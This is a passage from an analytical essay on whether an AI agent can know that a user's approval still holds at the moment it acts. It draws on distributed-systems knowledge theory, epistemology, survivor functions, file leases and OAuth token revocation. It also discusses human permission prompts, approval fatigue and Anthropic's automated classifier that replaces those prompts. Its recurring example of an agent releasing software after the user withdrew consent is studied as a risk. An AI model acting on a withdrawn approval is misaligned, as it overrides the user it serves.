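For some tasks that is enough. In atomic commitment, several databases must either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. A database may abandon the transaction if any of them voted against it or failed, and it needn't find out which happened. The release requires more, because a crash in the user's app doesn't give the agent permission to do anything.

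More senders can restore the inference. If at most f senders can fail, Goren and Moses show that silence from f + 1 of them is conclusive, because at least one was working and would have sent a message. The user's phone, laptop and office server might each record every withdrawal and send a separate notice. If at most two of them can crash, silence from all three shows that the user had not withdrawn consent. This assumes reliable connections, but one router failure could cut off all three devices if they share it. Lamport deals with faulty connections by sending the message along f + 1 paths that share no links or intermediate machines.

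Another remedy is to reverse the convention. The app could send a timestamped message every minute while the user consents, and the agent could treat silence as a reason to stop. If the latest message in its log is timestamped 9:28, the agent knows that consent held at 9:28, even without a limit on delivery times. A crash then stops the release, whereas under the earlier convention the agent would have taken the silence as consent. The drawbacks are that the app must send more messages and that a network failure also stops the release.

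Under the original convention, the network operator has to guarantee the five-minute limit. Lamport concedes that there may be no absolute limit in practice, and suggests choosing a δ long enough for almost all messages and treating any that arrive later as failures. With a longer limit, silence is more reliable evidence of consent, but the evidence is less current. If the limit were an hour, the agent at 9:30 would have learned nothing from half an hour of silence.

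### Rules that delay the effect of a withdrawal

The five-minute gap closes if a withdrawal takes effect only after the agent has had time to learn of it. The user and the agent's operator could agree that an approval counts until the agent receives notice of the withdrawal, or until five minutes after the user sends it. Let a stand for "the approval counts under the rule", which concerns the agent's authority to act.

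Under the receipt rule, *a* is a local fact because the agent can check its own log for the approval and for any notice. In run B, the notice arrives at 9:40, so the approval counts until then and the agent has authority to release the software at 9:30. The agent needs neither a clock nor a limit on how long notices take.

The five-minute rule does need a limit on how long notices take to arrive. If they arrive within five minutes and the agent has received none by 9:30, any withdrawal it hasn't heard about was made at 9:26 or later and takes effect at 9:31 or later. So the agent knows at 9:30 that the approval still counts. It doesn't need a clock to know this, because any withdrawal it hasn't heard about is always less than five minutes old.

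A longer period also lets the agent know something about the future. Suppose withdrawals take effect after eight minutes but notices still arrive within five. At 9:30, the earliest withdrawal the agent could have missed was made at 9:26 and would take effect at 9:34. So the agent knows the approval will count through 9:33, which is long enough for a publication that takes three minutes.

None of this gives the agent Kc. At 9:30 in run B the approval counts under the receipt rule, but the user withdrew ten minutes earlier and doesn't want the release. The agent still can't both release the software and meet a requirement never to act without the user's continuing consent. It can meet a different requirement, which is never to act without authority under the rule. An audit log entry of "authorised at 9:30" would therefore mislead a reader who took it to mean that the user consented at 9:30.

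An agent could know both that it has authority and that consent has ended. Suppose the rule recognises only notices from the cancel button, and at 9:22 the agent reads a message from the user in the team's chat: "I've changed my mind about the release, I'll cancel it when I get to my desk." The approval still counts under the rule, but if the user means it, consent has ended. The rule permits the agent to release the software but doesn't require it to, so a well-designed agent would hold off and ask.

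Whoever sets the rule has to guarantee that it applies, and the user should know about it when approving. A user who knowingly accepted a five-minute delay in return for an agent that can complete tasks has less reason to complain about a release at 9:30 than one who didn't know the rule. This is a reason to treat the release as authorised, but it doesn't show that the user still consented to it.

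The rules also differ in who suffers if a notice gets lost. Under the receipt rule, the approval stays in force and the user can't end it, much as in Renzo's objection about spam filters. Under the five-minute rule, a user who withdraws at 9:20 can be sure the approval ends at 9:25, but an agent that never receives the notice may go on to act without authority. The five-minute rule seems fairer when the agent's operator chose the network, since the operator is better placed to fix it.

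### A check joined to the action

Asking the user again just before the release still leaves a gap between the answer and the release, and the two-run argument applies however short that gap is. If the agent confirms that consent holds 50 milliseconds before releasing the software, a user who withdraws at a random moment in an hour has about one chance in 72,000 of doing so during the gap. That may be good enough for many purposes, but the agent still doesn't know that consent holds at the moment of release.

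More checks before the release don't help, because there is still a gap between the last check and the release. A check after the release can establish that consent held during it, provided that withdrawals are final. If the user still consents at 9:31, they also consented at 9:30, when the release happened. But this later check can't prevent a release the user didn't want.

The gap between the check and the release disappears if they form one step that no withdrawal can interrupt. The agent then knows that consent still holds when it acts.

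1. When the software comes out, the local state of whatever releases it includes the result of the check, "consent holds".
2. The check is accurate, so in every possible run with this local state, consent held at the moment of the check.
3. No withdrawal can fall between the check and the release.
4. Consent therefore holds at the release in every such run, which is what Kc means.

Some lawnmowers run only while the operator grips a bar on the handle. If the operator consents to the blade turning by gripping the bar, letting go withdraws consent and cuts the power in the same movement, so no separate message is needed.

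Online, the service that publishes the software would have to combine the check and the release into one step, and the check can cover only withdrawals that have reached the service. Suppose the user presses "cancel" 0.1 seconds before 9:30, and the signal takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. A release at exactly 9:30 then goes ahead without consent, even though the service checked its records in the same step. The check shows only that no withdrawal had reached the service, which establishes authority under a receipt rule with the service as the recipient.

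This is still a considerable improvement on a rule that makes the agent the recipient. A withdrawal can now stop the release at any time up to the commit point, the last moment at which the system can prevent an action from taking effect. This is true even if the agent has not received the withdrawal or its command spent an hour in a queue.

To know that consent itself holds, the service would have to block withdrawals during the last step. It could ask the user's device to confirm consent and disable the cancel button until the release is over. This is another persistence assumption, now lasting a second or two, and the user must have agreed to it for the same reason as before. The service's operator must guarantee that the check is accurate and leaves no gap in which the user could withdraw.

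### Without a clock or a limit on delay

If messages can take any length of time or never arrive, an agent learns almost nothing from silence. An agent that has received no notice by 9:30 can't rule out a withdrawal at 9:01, and it still can't at noon. The five-minute rule fails too, because the approval may have ended long before the agent hears about it. A commitment not to withdraw before 9:31 still works if it reaches the agent in time. The receipt rule also works for the agent, but the user can no longer count on being able to end the approval. A joined check stays safe but gets less done, because the software doesn't come out if the agent's command never reaches the service.

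An agent without a clock can't use a commitment that lasts until 9:30, because its log looks the same at 9:00 as it does at 9:45. It therefore doesn't know that consent holds even at 9:00, unless its local state distinguishes the moment a message arrives from the minutes that follow. It also can't use a period of silence to check past consent. If five minutes passed without a notice after it finished building the software, that would show the user still consented when it finished, but the agent can't tell when five minutes have passed.

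Known limits on how long other events take can partly replace the clock. Dan, Manohar and Moses (2017), in *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality*, study machines without clocks or timers that know the minimum and maximum time each message can take. In their simplest example, one machine sends messages to two others at the same moment. If the maximum delivery time to the first is shorter than the minimum delivery time to the second, the second machine knows when its message arrives that the first already has its own.

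The agent could use the same idea. When it finishes the build, it sends a request to a machine that always takes at least six minutes to answer. If the answer arrives before any notice does, the agent knows that the user still consented when the build finished. Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *Beyond Lamport's happened-before*, point out more generally that when delivery times are limited, the passage of time alone can provide information about distant events.

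#### Tracking a fact that someone else controls

Without clocks or limits on message delay, an agent can't keep exact track of whether its user consents. In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1985) consider processes, which are programs that affect one another only through messages. Each process has a complete record of its own events and no access to the records of other processes. A process is "sure" about a fact if it knows whether the fact is true, and a fact is local to a group of processes if the group is always sure about it.

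Chandy and Misra state three results about tracking a changeable fact that is local to other processes.

- A process can't track the fact exactly at all times.
- The process must be unsure about the fact while it is changing.
- The processes that control the fact can change it only if they know, at the point of change, that the tracking process is unsure.

The conference paper lists these results as applications of its theory and refers to the 1986 journal version for the full treatment. The impossibility of exact tracking follows from a lemma that the conference paper proves: if two groups with no members in common are both always sure about a fact, the fact never changes. Any event happens outside at least one of the groups, so it leaves that group's record unchanged. Since that group is always sure about the fact, the event can't have changed the fact's truth value either.

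We can treat the user and their app as one group and the agent as the other. The user's group is always sure whether the user consents. If the agent were always sure too, the user could never withdraw consent.

The other two results are also easy to derive when the user can withdraw consent without waiting for a message. The agent's record is the same just before and after the withdrawal, but consent holds only before it, so at both points the agent is unsure whether consent holds. The user's side can make the same withdrawal in every run in which its own record is the same, and the agent would be unsure in all of them. The user's side therefore knows that the agent is unsure.

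This also means that if an agent knew consent held, the user would be unable to withdraw it. Chandy and Misra prove that, in their model, a process can lose knowledge of a fact local to other processes only by sending a message. The user would therefore have to wait for the agent to send something before they could change their mind.

Aydin and Sivilotti, in *Remote Belief*, call this a loss of volition and find it too restrictive for most loosely connected systems. Their example is a shared printer. If the computers on its network knew, in the strict sense, that the paper tray was not empty, the printer couldn't run out of paper until each computer had sent a message releasing it. Real printers run out without such messages, so the computers never have this knowledge. Aydin and Sivilotti therefore replace knowledge with degrees of belief, based on the share of possible histories in which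 there is paper.

The disabled cancel button has the same problem. If the user's device waits to re-enable the button until the service reports that the release is over, and that report gets lost, the user can't withdraw consent for anything the approval still covers. Limiting how long the button stays disabled solves this, but it requires a clock.

Chandy and Misra also use their theory to show that no process can detect another's crash without time-outs. A crash is local to the crashed process, which sends nothing afterwards. An agent without a clock therefore can't tell whether it has heard nothing because the user is content or because the app has stopped working.

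These results are about systems without time, and Chandy and Misra say that most of them don't carry over once time is added. Under the commitment that lasts through 9:30, for example, the user regains the power to withdraw at 9:31, and the agent stops knowing that consent holds because its clock has moved on. Neither change requires a message. An agent with a clock can also track exactly any change that the user has scheduled in advance, such as consent that ends at 10:00. The two-run argument proves that even an agent with an accurate clock can't track an unscheduled withdrawal whose notice takes time to arrive.

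### Guarantors and points of failure

| Assumption | Who must guarantee it | What is then known | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't withdraw before 9:31 | The user, through an arrangement that makes early withdrawal ineffective | The agent knows through 9:30 that consent holds | An early withdrawal that ends consent anyway; the user's loss of authority; an agent without a clock |
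| Notice of any withdrawal arrives within five minutes | The user and their app for sending it, the network operator for delivery, the agent's operator for the log and clock | At time t, the agent knows that consent held at t − 5 minutes | A crashed app; a late or lost notice. Even when the guarantee holds, the last five minutes stay uncertain |
| A withdrawal takes effect when the agent receives notice | Whoever sets the rule, with the user's agreement | The agent knows that the approval counts, but not that the user consents | An incomplete log; a lost notice leaves the user unable to end the approval |
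| A withdrawal takes effect five minutes after the user sends it | Whoever sets the rule, with the user's agreement, and the network operator | The agent knows that the approval counts, but not that the user consents | A notice that takes more than five minutes or never arrives |
| The check and the release are one step | The operator of the service that releases the software | The service knows that consent holds if it learns of withdrawals instantly or can hold them back; otherwise it knows only that none has reached it | Any gap between check and release in which the user can withdraw; an inaccurate record |

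## Arguments for acting on probable consent

Most people act on each other's permission without any such guarantee. If a colleague said yesterday that you could borrow their projector, you would take it today without asking again, and nobody would blame you. Yet the colleague could have changed their mind overnight, so by the proof's definition you don't know that you still have permission. A standard that almost nobody meets in daily life seems too strict for an AI agent.

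This objection doesn't refute the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how people ordinarily use the word "know". The proof concerns an agent that must never act without consent, and the objection is to the word "never". One could defend the borrower by arguing that they do know they have permission, or that they don't need to know because permission is probable enough. Philosophers have mostly debated whether people in the borrower's position have knowledge.

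### The parked car

Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), imagines that you parked your car on Avenue A a few hours ago and remember exactly where. Most people would say you know where your car is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars every day in large American cities, and once they consider this, many people would say you don't know that nobody has stolen yours. If your car is on Avenue A, nobody has driven it away, so the two answers together seem to violate the closure principle, the principle that if you know one thing and recognise that another follows from it, you know the other thing too.

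Vogel explains the second answer by comparing car theft to a lottery. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds. It wouldn't be abnormal for the ticket to win, there is some statistical reason to think it might, and the holder has no better reason to dismiss this ticket than any other. The same applies to a company whose agents carry out 10,000 approved actions a day. If users withdraw one approval in 500 too late for the agents to find out before acting, about 20 actions a day go ahead without consent, and the agents can't tell which ones.

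The borrower may be better placed to know. Vogel contrasts the car with the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a zoo visitor looking at the animals in the zebra pen. They could be mules the zoo has painted, but zoos don't normally do that and the visitor has no reason to suspect it. Vogel thinks the visitor knows they aren't mules. Similarly, if your colleague has never gone back on a loan, withdrawing permission might be abnormal enough for you to know, in the ordinary sense, that you still have it.

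Dretske would accept both answers about the car and give up closure. *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014) reports his point that closure fails for other mental states. Someone can regret selling their house, for example, without regretting that they once owned it. But this reply would let an agent know that consent holds without knowing that the user hasn't withdrawn it, which doesn't help a principal who is worried about withdrawal. It also can't apply to the strict definition, under which an agent automatically knows whatever follows from what it knows.

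Vogel suggests instead that people change something between the two answers. Psychologists have found that people either exaggerate a small chance or treat it as zero, and that drawing attention to it can move them from one to the other. People might also demand more assurance once someone mentions theft. On the related "relevant alternatives" view, knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant possibilities, and theft becomes relevant when someone raises it. Vogel objects that, until someone mentioned theft, you would know that nobody had stolen your car, which seems plainly wrong.

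Denying knowledge in both cases is also problematic, because you would no longer know who the president is or that the Golden Gate Bridge is standing. The president might have had a fatal heart attack in the last five minutes, and a meteorite might just have hit the bridge. Vogel argues that this "semi-skepticism" follows from requiring certainty, whether or not one accepts closure, and suspects that there is no fully satisfactory account of these cases.

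The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* quotes a version of the closure principle by Hawthorne (2004) that applies only if you keep your original knowledge throughout the deduction, because you could lose it while deducing. An agent that spends twenty minutes working out what an approval allows has the same problem, since the approval could change in that time.

None of these replies affects how often users withdraw consent. Even if everyone agreed that the company's agents "know" they have consent whenever they have it, the agents would still carry out 20 actions a day without it. The better defence of the borrower is that permission is very probable and a mistake would do little harm. That defence applies to agents only when both conditions hold.

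### Assuming that nothing has changed

Computer programs that plan ahead also have to assume that most things stay as they were. A robot that paints a block should be able to infer that the block is still on the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* attributes the technical version of this problem to McCarthy and Hayes (1969), who asked how to describe an action's effects in logic without listing everything the action does not change.

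A common solution is default persistence, in which a program assumes that a fact stays true until something it knows about makes it false. An agent following this default would keep believing that its user consents until it received notice of a withdrawal. Unlike a receipt rule, the default doesn't affect when the approval stops being valid.

In *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, Scherl and Levesque extended one solution of the frame problem to knowledge. In their theory, a fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false. The agent tracks every situation it might be in and updates them all whenever an action occurs, so known facts stay known unless an action changes them. For example, if consent holds in all of these situations and the agent compiles the software, which has no effect on consent, then consent holds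 in all the updated situations and the agent still knows that it does.

This works because the theory assumes that every agent knows about every action, including the user's withdrawal. Kelly and Pearce (2015), in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, drop that assumption, so their agents must also consider every situation that hidden actions could have produced. To find out what an agent still knows, they check whether a fact would remain true after any one hidden action, then after any two, and so on until further steps make no difference. "Consent was given" passes this test because no action can undo it, but "consent holds" fails at the first step if the user can withdraw unseen. Kelly and Pearce conclude that an agent can't meaningfully claim to know a fact that hidden actions might have made false. Kelly and Pearce's theory agrees with Scherl and Levesque's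 when agents observe every action.

Another approach uses rules about what causes a change. In an example from *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, a robot stops holding an object only if it puts the object down. If the robot knows it hasn't done so, it can infer that it is still holding the object. Consent may likewise end only if the user withdraws it, but the agent can't check the user's actions the way the robot can check its own.

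Default persistence also has no time limit. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, point out that an agent may have to believe a fact persists indefinitely because it can never infer with certainty that something has ended it. Their later work gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train and can predict that it will be gone by their next ride, but not who will take it or when. A program that drops a fact only when it knows what ended it would still record the newspaper as being on the train. It would also treat a year-old approval the same as one given a minute ago.

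### How long consent is likely to last

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, replace the default with a survivor function, which gives the probability that a fact still holds a given time after it became true. They wanted a robot foreman to predict how long truck drivers would wait at a loading dock before leaving. In one example, the probability that a truck is still there falls by 5 percent every fifteen minutes.

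The simplest survivor function for consent assumes a constant withdrawal rate λ, so the probability that consent still holds after t hours is e^(−λt). If λ is 0.01 per hour, a user who still consents has about a 1 percent chance of withdrawing in the next hour. This rate is illustrative and doesn't come from data on real users.

| Time since approval | Probability that consent still holds |
|---|---|
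| 6 minutes | 0.999 |
| 30 minutes | 0.995 |
| 1 hour | 0.990 |
| 24 hours | 0.787 |
| 1 week | 0.186 |

For about one hour after the approval, the agent can be at least 99 percent confident that the user still consents, because e^(−0.01t) = 0.99 when t = −ln(0.99)/0.01 ≈ 1 hour. At the 9:30 release, half an hour after the approval, the chance that the user has withdrawn consent is about 1 in 200.

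These figures are for an agent that would never hear about a withdrawal. If it can hear about one, a reliable way to cancel can matter more than a recent approval. If notices always arrive within five minutes and none has come, only the last five minutes are in doubt, and the probability of consent is at least 0.999 however old the approval is. If notices are instant but one in ten gets lost, the probability after 24 hours of silence is 0.787/(0.787 + 0.1 × 0.213), or about 0.97.

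#### Why the rate is not constant

If the withdrawal rate is constant, a user who still consents is as likely to withdraw in the next hour whether they approved a minute ago or a month ago. Real users probably withdraw more often just after approving, when they notice a mistake, and hardly ever while they are asleep. Dean and Kanazawa found the exponential curve a poor fit for many processes because it falls fastest at the start. They expected the curve for waiting truck drivers to stay almost flat at first, fall steeply around the average waiting time, and then level off. So they added an initial delay with no decay and suggested straight-line decay as an alternative.

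Users also withdraw consent at different rates. Suppose half of them withdraw at a rate of 0.02 per hour and the other half never do. The average rate at the start is still 0.01, and after 24 hours the probability of consent is 0.81, close to the earlier figure. After a week it is 0.52, compared with 0.19 under the constant rate. Dean and Kanazawa recommend separate survivor functions when the data fall into distinct groups.

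An agent's operator could estimate withdrawal rates from past approvals, much as Dean and Kanazawa's system learns from trucks that left without being loaded. The operator would have to count the approvals that the agent used as well as those that users withdrew, because agents use most approvals before anyone withdraws them. If users withdrew 2 of 100 approvals after an hour and the agent used the other 98 after two hours, counting only the withdrawals would suggest that consent typically lasts an hour, when it usually lasts at least two.

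#### How new events change the estimate

Events can matter much more than the passage of time. In Dean and Kanazawa's example, an announcement that the factory closes in fifteen minutes makes some drivers leave, while free coffee and doughnuts make others more patient. Similarly, a test might find a serious fault in the software at 9:25, and the user might see the result. If half of all users would withdraw consent on seeing it, the agent's estimate of the probability that consent still holds should fall to about 0.5 at once, even though the approval is less than half an hour old.

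Other events are evidence that the user has already changed their mind. Suppose the agent puts the probability of consent at 0.995 and then sees that the user has deleted the announcement for the release. If 40 percent of users who have withdrawn consent would delete it, but 0.5 percent of those who still consent would, the deletion is 80 times as likely after a withdrawal. The odds of consent then fall from 199:1 to about 2.5:1, a probability of 0.71.

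Dean and Kanazawa warn that a general decay rate and a separate allowance for particular events can overlap, so an agent that applies both may count the same risk twice. If the rate of 0.01 already includes withdrawals that followed failed tests, an agent that sees a failed test should not subtract the full effect again.

### How confident the agent must be

A principal who accepts some risk might require consent to hold in at least 95 percent of an agent's releases. Zamir and Moses prove what this implies about the agent's degree of belief, meaning the probability that consent holds given the agent's local state. This probability depends on how the system works and how users behave, and it may differ from the figure a language model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Their main theorem is an equation:

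Probability that consent holds when the agent acts = the agent's average degree of belief when it acts

To see why, we can take all the runs in which the agent acts and group them by the agent's local state at that moment. Within each group, the agent's degree of belief that consent holds is the proportion of runs in which it does, weighted by each run's probability. Averaging these degrees of belief over the groups gives the overall probability that consent holds when the agent acts.

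The theorem covers actions that the agent performs at most once in a run, in systems with a clock and a known probability for every run. It also requires that, given the agent's local state, whether it acts is independent of whether consent holds. This is true if the local state determines the action, or if consent depends only on what has happened so far. Because of the second case, the theorem also applies to agents that sample their outputs.

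Because only the average matters, an agent can meet the requirement even if some of its releases are poorly supported. If it makes 80 percent of its releases with a belief of 0.995 and the other 20 percent on day-old approvals with a belief of 0.79, the average is 0.954, which meets the 95 percent requirement. Zamir and Moses prove that the share of actions in which belief reaches the required level can be arbitrarily small. An agent could have a belief of 0.9495 in 99 percent of its releases and be certain in the rest, for an average of 95 percent.

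A very high requirement forces the agent to be confident in most of the cases in which it acts. If consent must hold with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then its belief that consent holds must be at least 1 − ε in at least a proportion 1 − ε of those cases. For a 99 percent requirement, ε is 0.1, so the belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90 percent of cases. If it were below 0.9 in more than 10 percent of cases, the average chance of lacking consent would exceed 1 percent. A 99.99 percent requirement means a belief of at least 0.99 in at least 99 percent of cases. Zamir and Moses call this "probably approximately" knowing.

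An average is a bad standard for consent, however, because it allows the agent to act even when it knows the user has withdrawn. Zamir and Moses give an example in which Alice and Bob are supposed to fire together. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and Bob fires if he receives either. He replies with whether he will fire. Alice fires regardless of his answer, and they fire together 99 percent of the time that she fires. This satisfies a 95 percent requirement even though Alice sometimes fires after reading Bob's "No". If she held back in those cases, the figure would rise to 99.9 percent.

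It is better to apply the threshold to each action. Zamir and Moses prove that, under the same independence condition, if the agent's belief that consent holds is at least p every time it acts, consent holds in at least a proportion p of those cases. A per-action threshold also prevents the agent from offsetting risky releases for one user with very safe releases for another. An agent that has received notice of a withdrawal shouldn't act on the old approval at all.

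### When to ask again

How probable consent must be for an agent to act without asking depends on how much harm an unwanted action would do and how much of a burden asking would be. If p is the probability of consent, L the loss from acting without it and A the burden of asking, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than A. This assumes that asking reveals any withdrawal in time to stop the action.

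Suppose asking costs the equivalent of a dollar in delay and interruption, and users withdraw consent at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour without notifying the agent. If an unwanted action would cost $10, the agent should ask again after about ten and a half hours. For a $100 loss it should ask after an hour, and for a $10,000 loss after 36 seconds. A single time limit for every approval would be too long for some actions and too short for others.

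The calculation does not distinguish between the operator, who saves money by asking less often, and the principal, who suffers the unwanted actions. The principal should therefore have a say in the value of L. Acting without someone's consent can also wrong them even when it does no damage, and a sum of money may not capture that wrong.

#### What repeated prompts do to attention

Asking is also less useful if people stop reading the question, as Jenkins and colleagues expect them to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue." Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and auto mode replaces most requests for permission with an automated check. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives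 a newer figure of 97 percent.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

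The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change when it published the results. Even so, a refusal rate of 5 percent after 50 prompts is very low for clearly dangerous commands, and the decline suggests that each extra prompt makes later prompts less effective. The dollar assigned to asking in the earlier calculation doesn't include this effect.

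If people overlook a withdrawn approval as often as these testers overlooked danger, asking again loses most of its value. With a 1 percent chance of withdrawal and a one-dollar cost of asking, asking is worthwhile for losses above $100 if the user always notices, above about $735 if they notice 13.6 percent of the time, and above $2,000 if they notice 5 percent of the time. The action is just as risky as before, so a principal facing a large loss needs a better safeguard than another prompt. A user who clicks "approve" without reading may not want the action even then, so the probability that they want it can start well below 1.

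Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference is still a reason to ask fewer, larger questions.

Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that replaces the user, looks for dangerous actions and actions that don't match what the user asked for, rather than for withdrawn consent. It can't detect that a user has privately decided against a harmless release, or has sent a notice that hasn't arrived. The 89 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many stale approvals such a check would catch.

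### Matching the standard to the action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should decide whether an agent is authorised each time it uses a tool, instead of trusting it broadly in advance. Deciding each time allows a system to apply different standards within one task.

Assuming by default that consent persists suits actions that the user can easily see and undo, such as editing a draft, running tests or changing files in a private copy of the code. The agent can carry on until it receives a notice or sees some other sign that the user has changed their mind. If the agent is wrong about consent, the user loses a few minutes.

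A probability threshold suits actions that take some effort or money to reverse but do limited harm, such as making a refundable booking or releasing software to a small test group. The agent should estimate the probability that consent still holds from the age of the approval, the reliability of notices and any recent events, and ask again when the expected loss from acting outweighs the trouble of asking. Without data on withdrawals of consent, the estimate is a guess, and the operator should choose a cautious one.

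Strict knowledge that consent still holds is worth the effort when an action is irreversible and the harm would be severe, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, transfers someone's savings or publishes their medical records. The principal then needs a binding commitment or a consent check that is part of the action itself. If neither is available, they can perform the last step themselves or knowingly accept the remaining risk.

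Some users already divide their work in a similar way. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic checks for all of his own coding, but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

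## Expiry dates, leases and notice rules

File servers, online services and legal systems all have to act on permissions that may have been withdrawn. Their rules for doing so can help in three ways. A rule can change what has to be known, for example by treating an approval as valid until notice of its withdrawal arrives. It can provide more information about whether the permission still holds. It can also just limit how long someone keeps acting on a mistake. Two rules with the same expiry time can help in different ways.

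### Leases on files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses stale copies of computer files. Computers on a network keep local copies so that they don't have to request a file from the central server every time, but a copy goes stale when someone changes the original. Under a lease, the server sends a computer a copy and, for a fixed term, allows no change to the original without that computer's approval. The computer uses its copy only while the lease lasts, and discards the copy if it approves a change.

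In their example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and gets a ten-second lease on the program's file. If it runs the program again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server. When someone installs a new version, the server delays the installation until every leaseholder has agreed or, if it can't reach one, until that lease expires. A server that crashes must still honour the leases it granted earlier. The easiest way is to record the longest term it has granted and allow no changes for that long after it restarts.

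A lease is a persistence assumption that a server enforces. The server stops the original from changing during the term, so the workstation's copy stays accurate without updates. The workstation needs to know only whether the lease is still in force.

The same arrangement could work for consent, with the user's approval app in place of the server and a withdrawal in place of the new version. Suppose the app renews a ten-minute lease at 9:18 and the user presses "withdraw" at 9:20. If the agent is online, the app asks it to give up the lease, and the approval ends as soon as the agent agrees. If the agent is offline, the approval ends when the lease expires at 9:28. Either way, an agent that acts while it holds the lease knows that the approval is still in force. Unlike a delay in changing a file, a delay in withdrawing consent requires the user's agreement in advance. Gray and Cheriton also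 let leaseholders decide when to approve a change. An agent could therefore keep the lease to finish its task, and the user would have to wait for it to expire.

#### Choosing the term

Short leases need frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's model, N computers each read a file R times a second on average, and a lease lasts t seconds at the computer. The server handles 2NR/(1 + Rt) renewal messages a second, because each request and reply covers the read that prompted it and about Rt more. They measured R as 0.864 on one system, so a ten-second lease covers about 9.6 reads and cuts renewal traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if computers checked with the server on every read. Total server traffic fell by 27 percent, to within 5 percent of the level with a lease that never expires.

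Longer leases save little more than short ones and cause more delays. Changes to a file wait longer if a leaseholder has crashed, and a computer that has finished with the file can still hold up someone who wants to change it. Gray and Cheriton concluded that about 10 seconds suited their system and that 10 to 30 seconds would be adequate on slower networks. The holder must count the term as slightly shorter than the server does, to allow for delivery time and differences between their clocks. A holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired.

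Consent leases that short would be impractical if a person had to renew them. With ten-second leases, an eight-hour task would need 2,880 renewals. The app would have to renew them automatically, and each renewal would then show only that the user hadn't pressed "withdraw", not that they had thought again about whether to consent.

### Tokens that only expire

Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A name server attaches a "time to live" to each answer, and other machines may reuse the answer for that long. But nobody promises that the address will stay the same during that time. If the website's owner changes it, the stored answers are wrong until they expire.

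Most digital approvals with an expiry date only limit how long an agent can act on consent that has been withdrawn. An agent typically holds a token, a string of characters that it presents to a service as evidence of permission. If the agent gets a ten-minute token at 9:18, the user withdraws consent at 9:20 and nothing else stops the token, it works until 9:28. For those last eight minutes, the agent is relying on a stale approval. An offline agent given a ten-minute lease at 9:18 would also lose its permission at 9:28, but until then it would be relying on an approval that the user had agreed to leave in force. The agent with the token knows that it is invalid after 9:28, but before then it can't tell from the expiry time whether the user still consents.

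That limit protects users who forget about an approval or whose notice gets lost, and shorter token lifetimes protect them more. If a withdrawal is equally likely at any moment in a token's lifetime, the token outlasts the consent by half that lifetime on average, which is five minutes for a ten-minute token and fifteen days for a thirty-day one.

A fixed term doesn't spare the holder from checking if someone can break it silently. Gray and Cheriton describe an early Xerox file system in which locks had a minimum duration, but the system didn't reliably tell a computer when its lock had been broken. They count this as a lease of zero length, because the computer still had to check every time. The later Andrew file system put no time limit on copies and relied on notices of changes instead. When the server lost contact with a computer, it still let other people make changes, so the computer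 could be working from a stale copy. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could go on.

### Withdrawing and checking OAuth tokens

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user give an application access to their account at another service without sharing their password. An authorization server issues the application an access token to present to the service. It may also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens.

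Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specify how an application can have a token cancelled. The application sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it immediately. They add that in practice the invalidation may reach some servers before others, and ask implementers to keep that delay short. If the authorization server responds that it is temporarily unavailable, the application must treat the token as still existing.

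This request is meant for applications that no longer need a token, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled them. A user who changes their mind can revoke the permission separately, and applications have to be ready for a token to stop working at any time. An agent may therefore first learn of a withdrawal when a service refuses its token. Although the agent learns late, the user is still protected if the service refuses the token before the action takes effect.

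Which token someone cancels also matters. Authorization servers must support cancelling refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends support for cancelling access tokens. On a server without that support, cancelling the refresh token prevents the agent from getting new access tokens but leaves its current one working until it expires. Cancelling only the access token can be worse, because the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use that to get a new access token.

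How soon a cancelled access token stops working depends on its design. A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the authorization server, so it won't receive notice of a cancellation unless the operators build a separate channel to send one. Other tokens only point to a record that the service has to look up at the authorization server.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a service to look up a token's status. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether it is "active". This generally means that the server issued the token, the user hasn't revoked it and it is within its dates. If the token isn't active, the server shouldn't give the reason, so the service can't distinguish a withdrawal from an expiry. The query gives the token's current status to the service, which can still block the action, rather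 than to the agent.

Services may store the reply and reuse it, which reduces traffic but can let a withdrawn token keep working. Richer forbids storing a reply past the token's expiry time, but that can be a long way off. The token in one of his sample replies lasts 100 minutes. He suggests that highly sensitive services store no replies and check the token every time.
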